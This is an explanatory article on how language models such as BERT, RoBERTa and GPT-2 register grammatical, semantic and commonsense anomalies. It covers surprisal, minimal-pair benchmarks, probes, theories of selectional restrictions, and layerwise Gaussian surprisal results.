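# How language models internally register grammatical errors, category mismatches and semantic anomalies

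## What are linguistic anomalies, and how does a language model process them?

A linguistic anomaly is a fault that makes a sentence sound wrong, senseless or odd to people who speak the language. Psychologists have long used such faults to study how people process sentences, and computer scientists now use them in much the same way on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which compute how probable each word is in its context. Take the sentence "The plane lands on the runway" and four ways to spoil it:

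- "The plane land on the runway" has a verb in the wrong form.
- "The plane laughs on the runway" has a verb that calls for a person as its subject.
- "The plane lands on the tennis court" describes something that planes hardly ever do.
- "Runway the on lands plane the" has the right words in an order that is not English.

In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) name the first three faults and define them largely by how one would repair them. The first, a morphosyntactic anomaly, can be repaired by changing the inflected form of one word. The second violates a selectional restriction, a condition that a verb or other predicate places on the kind of thing its argument denotes, such as being animate. Philosophers call a sentence with this fault a category mistake, and a typical example is "the number two is green". Changing the noun repairs it, giving a sentence such as "The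 pilot laughs on the runway". The third, a commonsense anomaly, is acceptably worded but describes an atypical event, as in "the customer served the waitress".

Scrambled word order falls outside that scheme, but it is part of the best-known argument that being ungrammatical and being nonsensical are different faults. In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words backwards, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but any English speaker recognises that only the first is grammatical. Speakers read the first aloud with the intonation of a normal sentence, but give every word of the second a falling tone, as if reading a list. They also learn and recall the first more easily. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) points out that every neighbouring pair of words in the first clashes in meaning,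 although it has the same structure as "Fluffy orange cats sleep peacefully".

Chomsky also drew a second conclusion from the pair. Assuming that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English discourse, he argued that any statistical model would have to treat the two as equally "remote" from English. He was wrong about the models that people actually build. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text and found the first string about 200,000 times more probable than the second, a figure that *Social Evolution of Published Text and The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (Hao, 2025) explains that Chomsky's claim holds only for a model that counts whole sentences and so gives every unseen sentence the same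 score of zero. On Hao's reading, Chomsky's real point was that a learner needs some way to generalise from old sentences to new ones, which every language model has.

The two strings are clear cases, but others are disputed, and Li and colleagues concede that no widely accepted criterion separates ungrammaticality from semantic anomaly. Chomsky allowed in a footnote that "Colorless green ideas" might have a lower degree of grammaticalness than an ordinary sentence, which would make its nonsense a mild grammatical fault. The line between selectional restrictions and world knowledge is also unclear. In one set of test sentences, a hamster either "entertained a nearby backpack" or "lifted a nearby backpack". Li and colleagues count the first as a selectional violation and the second as a commonsense anomaly, though neither event could happen. The repair test doesn't help much with such pairs,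 because a better noun fixes both sentences. The classification depends on whether the verb itself imposes the condition, and theories of selectional restrictions disagree about that.

Researchers hoped that these faults differ in kind partly because of recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Early studies tied semantic anomalies to the N400, a negative voltage roughly 400 milliseconds after a word, and syntactic anomalies to the P600, a positive voltage roughly 600 milliseconds after a word. Researchers now test language models on sentences from this work, including one about a plane that "sailed through the air and laughed on the runway".

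### From words to probabilities

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one or a missing one. Tokens are the pieces of text the model processes. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may be split into several. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make its predictions fit a large body of text as closely as possible. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design from 2017 that can process a sequence's tokens in parallel.

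The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. At this stage "laughs" has the same vector whether "plane" or "pilot" comes before it (position aside), so the vector can't register a mismatch. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens' vectors into a token's vector, in proportions that depend on the sentence, and a further calculation transforms the result. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

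Many studies of anomalies use BERT, which Google released in 2018, or RoBERTa, a variant that Facebook trained on more data. Their smaller "base" versions have 12 layers above the initial lookup, and each hidden state contains 768 numbers. If every word of "The plane laughs on the runway" is one token, the model produces 6 × 13 = 78 hidden states, not counting those for the markers at either end of the sentence. Only the 72 hidden states above the initial lookup can reflect the clash between "plane" and "laughs". Newer models have more layers and longer vectors but follow the same general plan.

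After the last layer, the model turns a hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Earlier layers don't compute these probabilities, so studying what happens at layer 4, for example, requires another method.

Models also differ in which words they can use for a prediction. Masked models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are trained to predict tokens hidden by a placeholder, using the words on both sides. Left-to-right models, such as GPT-2 and the models behind today's chatbots, predict each token only from the ones before it. In a left-to-right model, the hidden states of "plane" are therefore the same whatever verb follows, and the anomaly can first show in the states of "laughs". In a masked model, the verb can also affect the states of "plane".

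The usual measure of how unexpected a word is goes by the name of output surprisal. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the word in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

Suppose that after "The plane", a left-to-right model gives "lands" a probability of 1/64. Since 1/64 is 2^−6, the surprisal of "lands" is 6 bits. If the model gives "laughs" a probability of 1/1,048,576, or 2^−20, the surprisal of "laughs" is 20 bits. Each extra bit of surprisal halves the probability, so the 14-bit difference means that "laughs" is 2^14, or 16,384, times less probable than "lands".

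Now suppose that "land" also has a surprisal of 20 bits, and so does "yaws", a rare but correct verb for a plane whose nose swings sideways. One of these three words has the wrong inflection, one violates a selectional restriction and one is correct, yet all three have the same surprisal. Li and colleagues object to likelihood scores for this reason, since the scores measure how anomalous a word is but don't identify the cause. The full probability distribution contains more information than this one number. An experimenter could, for instance, compare the total probability of all singular verbs with that of all plural ones, but would first need some idea of what the fault might be.

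A left-to-right model computes the surprisal of "laughs" from its hidden state at "plane", before it processes "laughs". With a masked model, the experimenter replaces "laughs" with a placeholder and reads off the probability the model assigns to the missing word. In both cases, output surprisal measures how improbable the word is given its context. Once the model processes the word itself, the effect appears in the hidden states from that position onward (or, in a masked model, across the whole sentence).

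### Minimal pairs and probes

For a whole sentence, a left-to-right model's word probabilities multiply together and their logarithms add up:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(word n | all earlier words)

The result is the string probability, which researchers often average per token. Masked models do not provide this probability directly, so a common substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood. To compute it, researchers mask each token in turn, take the log-probability the model assigns to that token, and sum the values.

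String probability is a poor guide to grammaticality across unrelated sentences. Each additional word multiplies the probability by a factor below one, so a grammatical sentence of twenty words will usually have a lower probability than an ungrammatical one of four. Averaging per token corrects for length but not for rare words, which lower the score of any sentence containing them. Chomsky similarly argued that if strings of equal length are ranked by their statistical closeness to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones will be scattered throughout the list. Pereira's figure covers only a single pair, so it does not refute this claim about the whole ranking.

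Researchers avoid this problem by using minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Because length and vocabulary are almost the same in both, a difference in probability has few explanations other than the difference in acceptability. The standard collection is *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote templates for 67 specific contrasts in English and generated 1,000 pairs for each, 67,000 in total. They group the contrasts into 12 phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement and the licensing of words like "ever", although *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) counts 13.

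A model scores a point whenever it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Warstadt and colleagues compared whole-sentence probabilities, while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad set of tests for language models, uses the average per token. To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 crowd workers judge five pairs from each contrast. The majority vote matched the labels in 96.4 per cent of cases, and individual judgements matched in 88.6 per cent. GPT-2, the best model they tried, was right on about four pairs in five. It did very well on agreement and much worse on subtler rules, such as those governing which positions a question word can move from.

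BLiMP is mostly a test of grammar, but it includes some errors that researchers classify differently. One of its contrasts pairs "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" with "Amanda was respected by some picture". Warstadt and colleagues file this under argument structure, next to errors such as "Rose wasn't boasting Mark", whereas Li and colleagues use the same pairs as examples of semantic anomaly. A BLiMP score is therefore not purely a measure of syntax.

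*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already acknowledged some odd sentences ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but argued that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in probability still comes from the grammar. This defence seems fair for comparisons within a pair, but it is weaker for anyone who uses the acceptable sentences as examples of normal English, since some of them are already semantically odd.

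Hao observes that a model can rank minimal pairs correctly without any notion of error, because it only has to assign the incorrect sentence a lower probability than the correct one. Hao also claims that language models have no concept of well-formedness at all. The rankings cannot settle this stronger claim, because a model could produce the same rankings with or without an internal record of grammaticality.

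One way to look for such a record is to train a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether hidden states carry a given distinction. To probe for grammaticality, researchers run a few thousand labelled sentences through the model and save the hidden states from one layer. They then fit a rule that multiplies each of the 768 numbers in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and classes the sentence as ungrammatical if the total passes a threshold. Fitting the rule doesn't change the language model. If the rule also works on sentences it wasn't fitted to, the hidden states at that layer carry information that correlates with grammaticality. Repeating this for each layer shows how the probe's accuracy varies with depth.

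Such a curve must be interpreted with care. The probe learns from labels, and Warstadt and colleagues warn that with any classifier of this kind, it is hard to separate what the model encodes from what the classifier learned in training. If the labels coincide with something simpler, such as word frequency, the probe can succeed without detecting grammaticality. The model may also make its predictions without using a distinction that a probe can recover from its hidden states. To find out whether the model uses the distinction, researchers must alter the hidden states in a running model and see whether the output changes.

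## How would a type check differ from graded surprisal?

A model could give "laughed" a low probability after "the plane" for two reasons. It might compare the subject's category with the category the verb calls for and register a mismatch, which would be a type check. Or, on the graded-surprisal hypothesis, it might register only that planes and laughing seldom go together in text, just as it registers any other unlikely combination. An experimenter can't tell which hypothesis is right from the low probability alone, because both predict it.

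### A type check in a small grammar

Formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that describes meaning with logic, treats an intransitive verb as a function. Its input is an individual and its output is "true" or "false". A typed grammar adds a statement of which inputs the function accepts. A very small one might contain these entries:

- "the pilot" has the type *animate*.
- "the plane" has the type *artefact*.
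- "laughed" takes an animate input and returns a truth value.
- "landed" takes any physical object and returns a truth value.

Before combining a subject with a verb, the grammar checks whether the subject's type is the verb's input type or a subtype of it. Animate and artefact are both subtypes of physical object. "Laughed" takes an animate subject, so "The pilot laughed" passes, and whether it is true then depends on what the pilot did. "Landed" takes any physical object, so "The plane landed" passes too. "The plane laughed" fails because artefact is neither animate nor a subtype of it, so the verb, treated as a function, has no value for that input. The computation stops before the sentence can be evaluated as true or false, much as many programming languages stop with a type error when a program tries to divide a number by a piece of text. The grammar never uses information on how often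 people write about planes laughing.

It may seem simpler to let the sentence be false. Asher (2014), in *Selectional Restrictions, Types and Categories*, explains what goes wrong if we do. In his notation, a typed verb has the condition attached to its input, where λx marks the slot for the subject:

λx: animate. laughed(x)

The simpler version makes the condition part of what the verb asserts:

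λx. (laughed(x) and animate(x))

On this version, "The plane laughed" is false because planes aren't animate. But then "The plane didn't laugh" is true for the same reason, and should sound like an ordinary report. Asher's example is "John didn't hit Mary", which would be true whenever John or Mary was not a physical object, and that is clearly not what the sentence means.

Output surprisal can disagree with the type check about which word is worse. The probabilities here are invented:

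| Verb after "The plane" | Probability | Output surprisal | Type check |
|---|---|---|---|
| landed | 0.2 | 2.3 bits | passes |
| laughed | 0.0001 | 13.3 bits | fails |
| yawed | 0.00001 | 16.6 bits | passes |

"Yawed" is correct but rare, and here it is ten times less probable than "laughed". The well-typed verb therefore has the higher surprisal, by 3.3 bits, and any threshold low enough to flag "laughed" also flags "yawed".

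### What the check would have to consult

The toy grammar assumes each word has a type. Linguists and philosophers have disagreed for sixty years about what kind of information a type is, and the answer affects what one should look for in a model.

Katz and Fodor's *Structure of a Semantic Theory* (1963) treats anomaly as a by-product of how context settles the sense of an ambiguous word. Their dictionary entries break each sense down into semantic markers, such as (Human) or (Male). "Light" has one sense marked for colour and another for weight, and in "The stuff is light enough to carry" the words "enough to carry" exclude the colour sense. Anomaly results when the rest of the sentence excludes every sense of a word, as in their example of a wall "covered with silent paint".

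Chomsky then moved much the same features into grammar. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he marked "boy" as animate, "sincerity" as abstract and inanimate, and "admire" as taking an animate subject, which makes "Sincerity admires the boy" ungrammatical. Ofra Magidor's *Category Mistakes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Chomsky's main argument. English speakers say "the boy who is next to the table" but "the book which is next to the table", so grammar already needs an animacy feature, and the same feature can explain why category mistakes are ungrammatical. On this account, "the plane laughed" has the same sort of fault as "the plane land", and one might expect the two to leave similar traces in a model.

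Magidor gives several reasons to doubt the account. Hebrew has a verb for picking grapes that speakers can't use for dates, and another for putting on socks that they can't use for gloves. Chomsky's method would need features for being a grape and being a sock, which no other rule of grammar uses. Category mistakes and ungrammatical strings also behave differently inside longer sentences. "John said that the number two is green" is a good report, while "John said that rides boy the on" is as ungrammatical as the string it contains. And "That is green" is fine if the speaker means a pen and odd if the speaker means the number two, although its grammar is the same in both cases.

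James McCawley argued that selectional restrictions are semantic and can draw on any part of a word's meaning. Resnik (1996), in *Selectional constraints*, cites two of his examples: "devein", which applies only to shrimps or prawns, and "diagonalize", which applies only to matrices. McCawley also pointed out that a restriction applies to what the whole phrase denotes, so a toy soldier counts as a toy, whatever the type of "soldier" on its own. If he is right, a language model could not run the check on the vectors from its initial lookup, because it would first need at least one layer of attention to combine "toy" with "soldier".

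*The role of semantics in a grammar* (McCawley, 1968) also compared selectional restrictions with presuppositions, and Asher builds his theory on this comparison. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke, and so does "George didn't stop smoking". Asher shows that selectional restrictions likewise survive negation and questions. "The number two didn't hit Bill" and "Is the number two soft?" are as odd as the affirmative statements. An explicit supposition can remove the oddness, as in "If numbers were physical objects, then the number two could have been red". On Asher's view, each predicate carries a type presupposition about its argument, and understanding a sentence involves what he calls type checking.

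Asher's types have to be much finer than those of Montague grammar, the classic system of formal semantics, which has a single basic type for all individuals and another for truth values. "Apple", for instance, might presuppose that its argument is the offspring of a plant. Saying "Those are apples" about pears is then false, while saying it about cars is anomalous. To separate the two, Asher considers whether a competent speaker could believe the sentence. Someone could believe that tigers are robots and dissect one to find out, but it is hard to make sense of anyone believing that tigers are literally financial institutions. A noun can also have two types at once. Balletta and Domaneschi (2019) explain that "lunch" covers both a physical object and an event, and "lasted two hours" applies to the event.

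For much of the history of the debate, the most popular view has been that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless, which fits a grammar that returns no value for them. Magidor's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives several arguments that they do have meaning. "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush is pregnant" is a meaningful report, which is hard to explain if part of it has no meaning. Metaphors such as "She dropkicked the idea noisily off the nearest cliff" also make sense, and on many theories of metaphor the listener understands them through their literal meaning. Finally, if a theory has a rule that gives meanings to "This desk is green" and "Two is prime", the same rule gives a meaning to "Two is green" unless someone adds a special exception.

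Magidor also objects to Asher's view that "is green" presupposes that its subject is a concrete object. If it did, it would sound wrong for a philosopher to point out that afterimages have colours too and then call a particular afterimage green, but this sounds fine. Magidor proposes that "is green" presupposes only that its subject has a colour. Whether people think such a presupposition holds can depend on their beliefs. "The priest is pregnant" sounds like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are male, but not to people who know of churches that ordain women.

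If Magidor is right, a type check in a model would have to mark "the plane laughed" as defective, but could still let the model work out a meaning for it. The check would also have to respond to what the text has already established, which a fixed table of word types could not do.

### Preference as a matter of degree

Resnik doubts that the conditions are all-or-nothing in the first place. The adjective "blue" mostly applies to physical things with surfaces, yet the sky is blue, and so is ocean water well below the surface. He suggests that predicates have preferences among classes of arguments, and that one can measure these by counting. His classes come from WordNet, a database that sorts nouns into nested categories such as person, beverage and liquid. In Resnik, in *Selectional Preference and Sense Disambiguation*, the example is "buzz". Over all verbs, a subject is more likely to be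 a person than an insect, but with "buzz" insects become more likely than usual and people less so. Selectional preference strength measures the total size of such shifts for a predicate p:

S(p) = Σ P(c | p) × log₂ [P(c | p) / P(c)]

The sum runs over all classes c. P(c) is how often a class fills the argument position across all predicates, and P(c | p) is how often it does so with predicate p. The sum is the number of bits of information the predicate carries about its argument. To score a single class, Resnik divides that class's term by the sum, which gives the class's selectional association.

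Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all subjects are people, a quarter are vehicles and a quarter are anything else. Among the subjects of "laughed", the shares are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. People contribute 0.98 × log₂(0.98/0.5) = 0.951 bits, and the other two classes contribute 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.25) = −0.046 bits each, so the sum, S, is about 0.859 bits. The association between "laughed" and vehicles is −0.046/0.859, or about −0.05. If 98 per cent of the subjects of "yawed" are vehicles and each of the other classes makes up 1 per cent, the same calculation gives vehicles an association of about 1.06.

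So Resnik's measure ranks "yawed" and "laughed" correctly without any type check. The rarity of "yawed" doesn't affect the result, because the measure takes the verb as given. This weakens the argument from the table of verbs above. The misranking shows that output surprisal differs from a type check, but a model could avoid the error by tracking which classes of noun go with which verbs.

Resnik applied the measure to the direct objects of verbs in the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, and got mostly sensible results. "Drink" had a strength of 4.38 and "eat" 3.51, while "find" had 0.96 and "have" 0.43. But the measure reflects what people tend to mention, which isn't always what the verb allows. "Push" scored fairly high at 2.87, although people can push practically any physical object, because 27 per cent of the things pushed in the corpus were buttons.

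Resnik also tested the measure on 16 pairs of sentences from an earlier experiment, such as "The mechanic warned the driver" and "The mechanic warned the engine". Human raters had given the implausible object a lower average score in 15 of the pairs. The measure scored the plausible object higher in 11 pairs, and in 13 once Resnik picked the right sense of each noun by hand. Ten of the plausible objects never occurred with their verbs in the corpus, so their scores came from other nouns in the same classes. But the measure gave "engine" a rather high score as an object of "warn" (3.61, against 4.73 for "driver"). People are physical entities, so a verb that mostly takes people also appears to prefer physical entities, including engines. A type check for animacy would reject "engine" as an object of "warn".

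The formula also blurs the boundary by giving forbidden and merely neutral arguments the same score. A class that is exactly as common with the verb as elsewhere has an association of zero, and so does a class that never occurs with the verb, because the term is multiplied by P(c | p). The plain ratio P(c | p)/P(c) distinguishes the two cases, but it is still a matter of degree.

### Five tests

Resnik's model is a useful third hypothesis about what happens inside a language model, between a type check and graded surprisal. It appears as "class preference" in the table, which lists the results that each hypothesis predicts.

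| Test | Type check | Class preference | Graded surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence from probability.** Compare mismatches with well-typed words of equal output surprisal. | Hidden states still separate them | Hidden states still separate them | Nothing separates them except surprisal |
| **Generalisation.** Fit a probe on some predicates and categories and try it on others. | Detects new mismatches but not other improbable sentences | Detects new mismatches, and also milder cases of poor fit | Responds to anything improbable |
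| **Sharp boundary.** Replace the argument step by step with less and less suitable ones. | A jump where the category changes | A gradual change | A gradual change |
| **Selective causal effect.** Alter or remove the suspected component. | Changes the handling of mismatches only | Changes how well all arguments fit their verbs | Changes predictions in general |
| **What a mismatch triggers.** Follow the model's states after the clash. | A separate step of rejection or reinterpretation | No separate step | No separate step |

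The test of independence needs carefully matched sentences. If an experimenter compares "laughed" with "yawed", a difference might arise only because one verb is rarer. It is safer to keep the verb and change the subject, for instance by comparing "The plane laughed" with a sentence about a solemn person who is equally unlikely to laugh. Without such matching, all three hypotheses predict a difference. Even a clear difference between matched sentences would not rule out class preference.

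A type check requires a signal about the relation between two words, one that appears for "the plane laughed" but not for "the plane landed" or "the pilot laughed". Finding that hidden states at "plane" contain the information that planes are inanimate is not enough, because a model needs that information to predict the next word well under either hypothesis. The test of generalisation is whether the same signal appears when a number is green or someone drinks an idea. A negative result would be hard to interpret, since a model might have separate checks for animacy and colour, as the very specific Hebrew verbs might suggest. A positive result would be weak evidence if the probe also responded to rare verbs.

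A test for a sharp boundary needs nouns spread along a scale. In *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"*, Tjuatja, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 19 people rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each of 233 nouns was to be an agent, the one who acts in an event. They also measured how strongly language models preferred the label "agent" to "patient" for each noun. The closest match came from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, whose preferences correlated with the human ratings at 0.94, almost as high as the 0.97 between two groups of raters. Agency is related to animacy but isn't the same property. Still, the result suggests that a model can have finely graded information about the nouns that a type check would have to sort into two groups.

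The shape of the response therefore may not show which mechanism produced it. A type check would give a gradual curve if the model's classification of nouns such as "robot" as animate or inanimate was uncertain. A purely graded quantity would appear to jump if a later layer amplified small differences around some value. A jump would be stronger evidence of a type check if it came at the same place for many verbs that share a restriction, regardless of the probabilities of the individual sentences.

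Interventions can avoid some of these problems if the experimenter measures more than the effect on category mismatches. Suppose that removing a feature makes "laughed" more probable after "the plane". That result would be consistent with all three hypotheses. It would favour a type check only if agreement errors, such as "the plane land", and well-typed oddities, such as a plane landing on a tennis court, stayed as improbable as before. If they also became more probable, the feature would more likely contribute to prediction in general.

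Finally, a mismatch doesn't always lead to rejection. When a waiter says "The ham sandwich left without paying", the listener takes the phrase to mean the customer who ordered it. Asher holds that "The number two is red" is acceptable only if "the number two" similarly shifts to some other denotation. Linguists call this shift coercion. With a type check, the clash itself would trigger the shift, so the hidden states for "sandwich" or for later words should move towards those for a person only when the types clash. Under graded surprisal, a restaurant setting would simply make the sentence less improbable. Because the setting should lower the surprisal of "left" under any of the hypotheses, experiments on coercion and metaphor have to examine how the model represents the sandwich.

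## At which layers do different anomalies first appear?

Before applying any of the five tests inside a model, an experimenter has to find which layers register an anomaly. In 2021, Li and colleagues looked for these layers in BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, for each of the three kinds of anomaly they had defined. Those models date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by today's standards, and researchers such as Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, have since studied other models. But *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) still summarises the 2021 finding in general terms, stating that morphosyntactic violations typically register in earlier layers than semantic ones and that commonsense anomalies often don't register in any layer. This is accurate for RoBERTa, with one exception, but not for BERT or XLNet.

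### A surprisal score for every layer

A model computes probabilities only after its last layer, so Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) needed another measure for the earlier layers. They measured how far a hidden state lies from the hidden states that ordinary text produces at the same layer. For ordinary text, they used 1,000 random sentences from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of English from many genres. (Their released code, *layerwise anomaly*, uses a four-million-word sample of the corpus.) At about 15 tokens per sentence, the 1,000 sentences give some 15,000 hidden states for each layer.

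To each layer's hidden states they fitted a multivariate Gaussian, which is the bell curve extended to many dimensions. It has a mean vector μ, the centre of the cloud of hidden states, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely each of the 768 numbers varies and how each pair of them varies together. The layerwise surprisal of a new hidden state y is its negative log likelihood under this Gaussian:

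layerwise surprisal(y) = −log p(y | μ, Σ) = ½d² + ½ × 768 × log 2π + ½ log |Σ|

A sentence's score is the sum over its tokens. Only the first term depends on y, and the other two are constants for the layer. The d in the first term is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far y is from the centre relative to the cloud's own spread:

d² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

Suppose each point has two numbers instead of 768, and the cloud is centred on (0, 0). The two numbers are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25 (standard deviations of 2 and 0.5). The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the centre, and its squared distance is 2²/4 = 1. The point (0, 1) is closer to the centre in ordinary distance, but it is two standard deviations away, and its squared distance is 1²/0.25 = 4. Its layerwise surprisal is therefore higher by half the difference between the squared distances, or 1.5.

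The distance also depends on correlations. Suppose both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, so the two numbers usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a squared distance of about 1.1, while (1, −1) has a squared distance of 10, although neither of its numbers is unusual alone. Li and colleagues found that much of the information about anomalies is in such combinations. They tested the method on BLiMP, counting a pair as correct when the unacceptable sentence had the higher layerwise surprisal. RoBERTa's accuracy was 0.830 with the full covariance matrix and 0.755 when they ignored the correlations.

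That 0.830 is slightly better than the 0.801 that GPT-2 achieved with whole-sentence probabilities, which is impressive for a method fitted without any ungrammatical sentences. Accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 fitting sentences. A more flexible model of the cloud didn't improve accuracy much either, since a mixture of eight Gaussians reached 0.849 and one of sixteen fell back to 0.827. Accuracy was highest at layer 9 in BERT, layer 11 in RoBERTa and layer 6 in XLNet. It dropped sharply at the last layer in all three models, probably because that layer is specialised for predicting words.

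The Gaussian isn't trained on labels, so it can't be misled, as a probe can, by labels that coincide with something simpler. But it can miss anomalies that a probe would detect. In the first example above, moving a point from (0, 0) to (1, 0) adds only 0.25 to its squared distance, because ordinary text already varies a lot in that direction. If anomalous sentences always moved the hidden state by that amount and nothing else affected the first number, a probe could detect all of them, but the layerwise surprisal would hardly change. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the model has no information about the fault.

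To compare kinds of anomaly, Li and colleagues used pairs of sentences, each with an anomalous sentence and a control. At each layer, they subtracted the control's surprisal from the anomalous sentence's, averaged the differences across pairs, and divided by their standard deviation. The result, called the surprisal gap, reflects both how much higher the anomalous sentences' surprisal is and how consistently it is higher. For example, differences of 1, 2, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the gap is 2.8. Differences of −2, 0, 4 and 6 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 3.2, so the gap is only 0.6. If the differences follow a bell curve, a gap of 1 means that the anomalous sentence has higher surprisal in about 84 per cent of pairs.

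### Twelve sets of sentences

Three of the twelve tasks come from BLiMP. The other nine use sentences that psychologists wrote for experiments on human readers (Osterhout and Mobley, 1995; Federmeier and Kutas, 1999; Osterhout and Nicol, 1999; Pylkkänen and McElree, 2007; Urbach and Kutas, 2010; Warren and colleagues, 2015; Chow and colleagues, 2016). Brackets in the table give the wording of the control sentence.

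| Kind of anomaly | Task | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphosyntactic | BLiMP, subject and verb | 2,000 | These casseroles disgusts (disgust) Kayla. |
| Morphosyntactic | BLiMP, determiner and noun | 2,000 | Craig explored that grocery stores (store). |
| Morphosyntactic | Osterhout and Nicol | 90 | The cats won't eating (eat) the food that Mary gives them. |
| Semantic | BLiMP, animacy | 2,000 | Amanda was respected by some picture (waitresses). |
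| Semantic | Pylkkänen and McElree | 70 | The pilot amazed (flew) the airplane after the intense class. |
| Semantic | Warren and colleagues | 30 | Corey's hamster entertained (explored) a nearby backpack … |
| Semantic | Osterhout and Nicol | 90 | The cats won't bake (eat) the food that Mary gives them. |
| Semantic | Osterhout and Mobley | 90 | The plane sailed through the air and laughed (landed) on the runway. |
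| Commonsense | Warren and colleagues | 30 | Corey's hamster lifted (explored) a nearby backpack … |
| Commonsense | Federmeier and Kutas | 34 | "Checkmate," … She was getting to be really good at monopoly (chess). |
| Commonsense | Chow and colleagues | 44 | The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer (customer the waitress) had served. |
| Commonsense | Urbach and Kutas | 120 | Prosecutors accuse sheriffs (defendants) of committing a crime. |

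The psychologists wrote far fewer pairs than BLiMP's templates produce, but controlled them for things like word frequency and had people check their acceptability.

In RoBERTa, the surprisal gap for the morphosyntactic tasks is already large at layers 3 and 4. For four of the five semantic tasks, it stays small until about layer 9, and for the four commonsense tasks, it is near zero at every layer. Li and colleagues set no threshold for when a gap counts as having appeared, so these layer numbers come from reading their curves. They note that the order agrees with Tenney and colleagues' earlier finding that syntactic information appears in earlier layers than semantic information. However, that finding was for BERT, where Li and colleagues found no clear semantic gaps.

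The contrast between the last two groups matters more than the order of the first two for deciding between a type check and graded surprisal. A type check would flag the laughing plane but not the accused sheriff, since a sheriff is the right kind of thing to accuse. RoBERTa's hidden states fit that description rather well. Whether categories or probabilities explain the fit depends on how improbable the two kinds of sentence are under the model.

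### Hidden states compared with predictions

Li and colleagues partly checked this. They replaced the word that differs within a pair with a placeholder and counted how often the model gave the control word a higher probability than the anomalous one. They then compared these accuracies with those of the Gaussian method at the layer that had done best on BLiMP. The placeholder method requires both words to be single tokens in every model, so they dropped about 30 per cent of the pairs. They also left out the pairs from Chow and colleagues, because the sentences in each pair differ in two places. An asterisk marks results that were no better than guessing by their test.

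| Task | RoBERTa, Gaussian | RoBERTa, masked | BERT, Gaussian | BERT, masked | XLNet, Gaussian | XLNet, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Morphosyntactic** | | | | | | |
| BLiMP, subject and verb | 0.971 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.827 | 0.584 |
| BLiMP, determiner and noun | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.591 |
| Osterhout and Nicol | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.901 | 0.718 |
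| **Semantic** | | | | | | |
| BLiMP, animacy | 0.767 | 0.754 | 0.644 | 0.787 | 0.675 | 0.657 |
| Pylkkänen and McElree | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.727 | 0.955 | 0.636* | 0.727 |
| Warren and colleagues | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.556* | 1.000 | 0.667* | 0.556* |
| Osterhout and Nicol | 0.841 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.957 | 0.507* | 0.783 |
| Osterhout and Mobley | 0.906 | 0.981 | 0.528* | 1.000 | 0.302* | 0.774 |
| **Commonsense** | | | | | | |
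| Warren and colleagues | 0.750 | 0.450* | 0.600* | 0.550* | 0.300* | 0.600* |
| Federmeier and Kutas | 0.583* | 0.875 | 0.458* | 0.708* | 0.625* | 0.667* |
| Chow and colleagues | 0.432* | – | 0.591* | – | 0.568* | – |
| Urbach and Kutas | 0.485* | 0.939 | 0.470* | 0.924 | 0.500* | 0.712 |

The sentences from Urbach and Kutas give the sharpest contrast. RoBERTa's predictions favour the typical word (an accused defendant rather than an accused sheriff, for example) in 93.9 per cent of pairs, but the hidden states at layer 11 give the anomalous sentence the higher score in only 48.5 per cent. At that layer, the anomalous sentences lie no further from ordinary text than the typical ones. Federmeier and Kutas's monopoly and chess sentences show a weaker version of the same contrast, at 87.5 against 58.3 per cent. Layerwise surprisal is therefore not just an earlier measurement of output surprisal.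 Li and colleagues also conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for different kinds of anomaly, but a difference in layers isn't enough to establish that.

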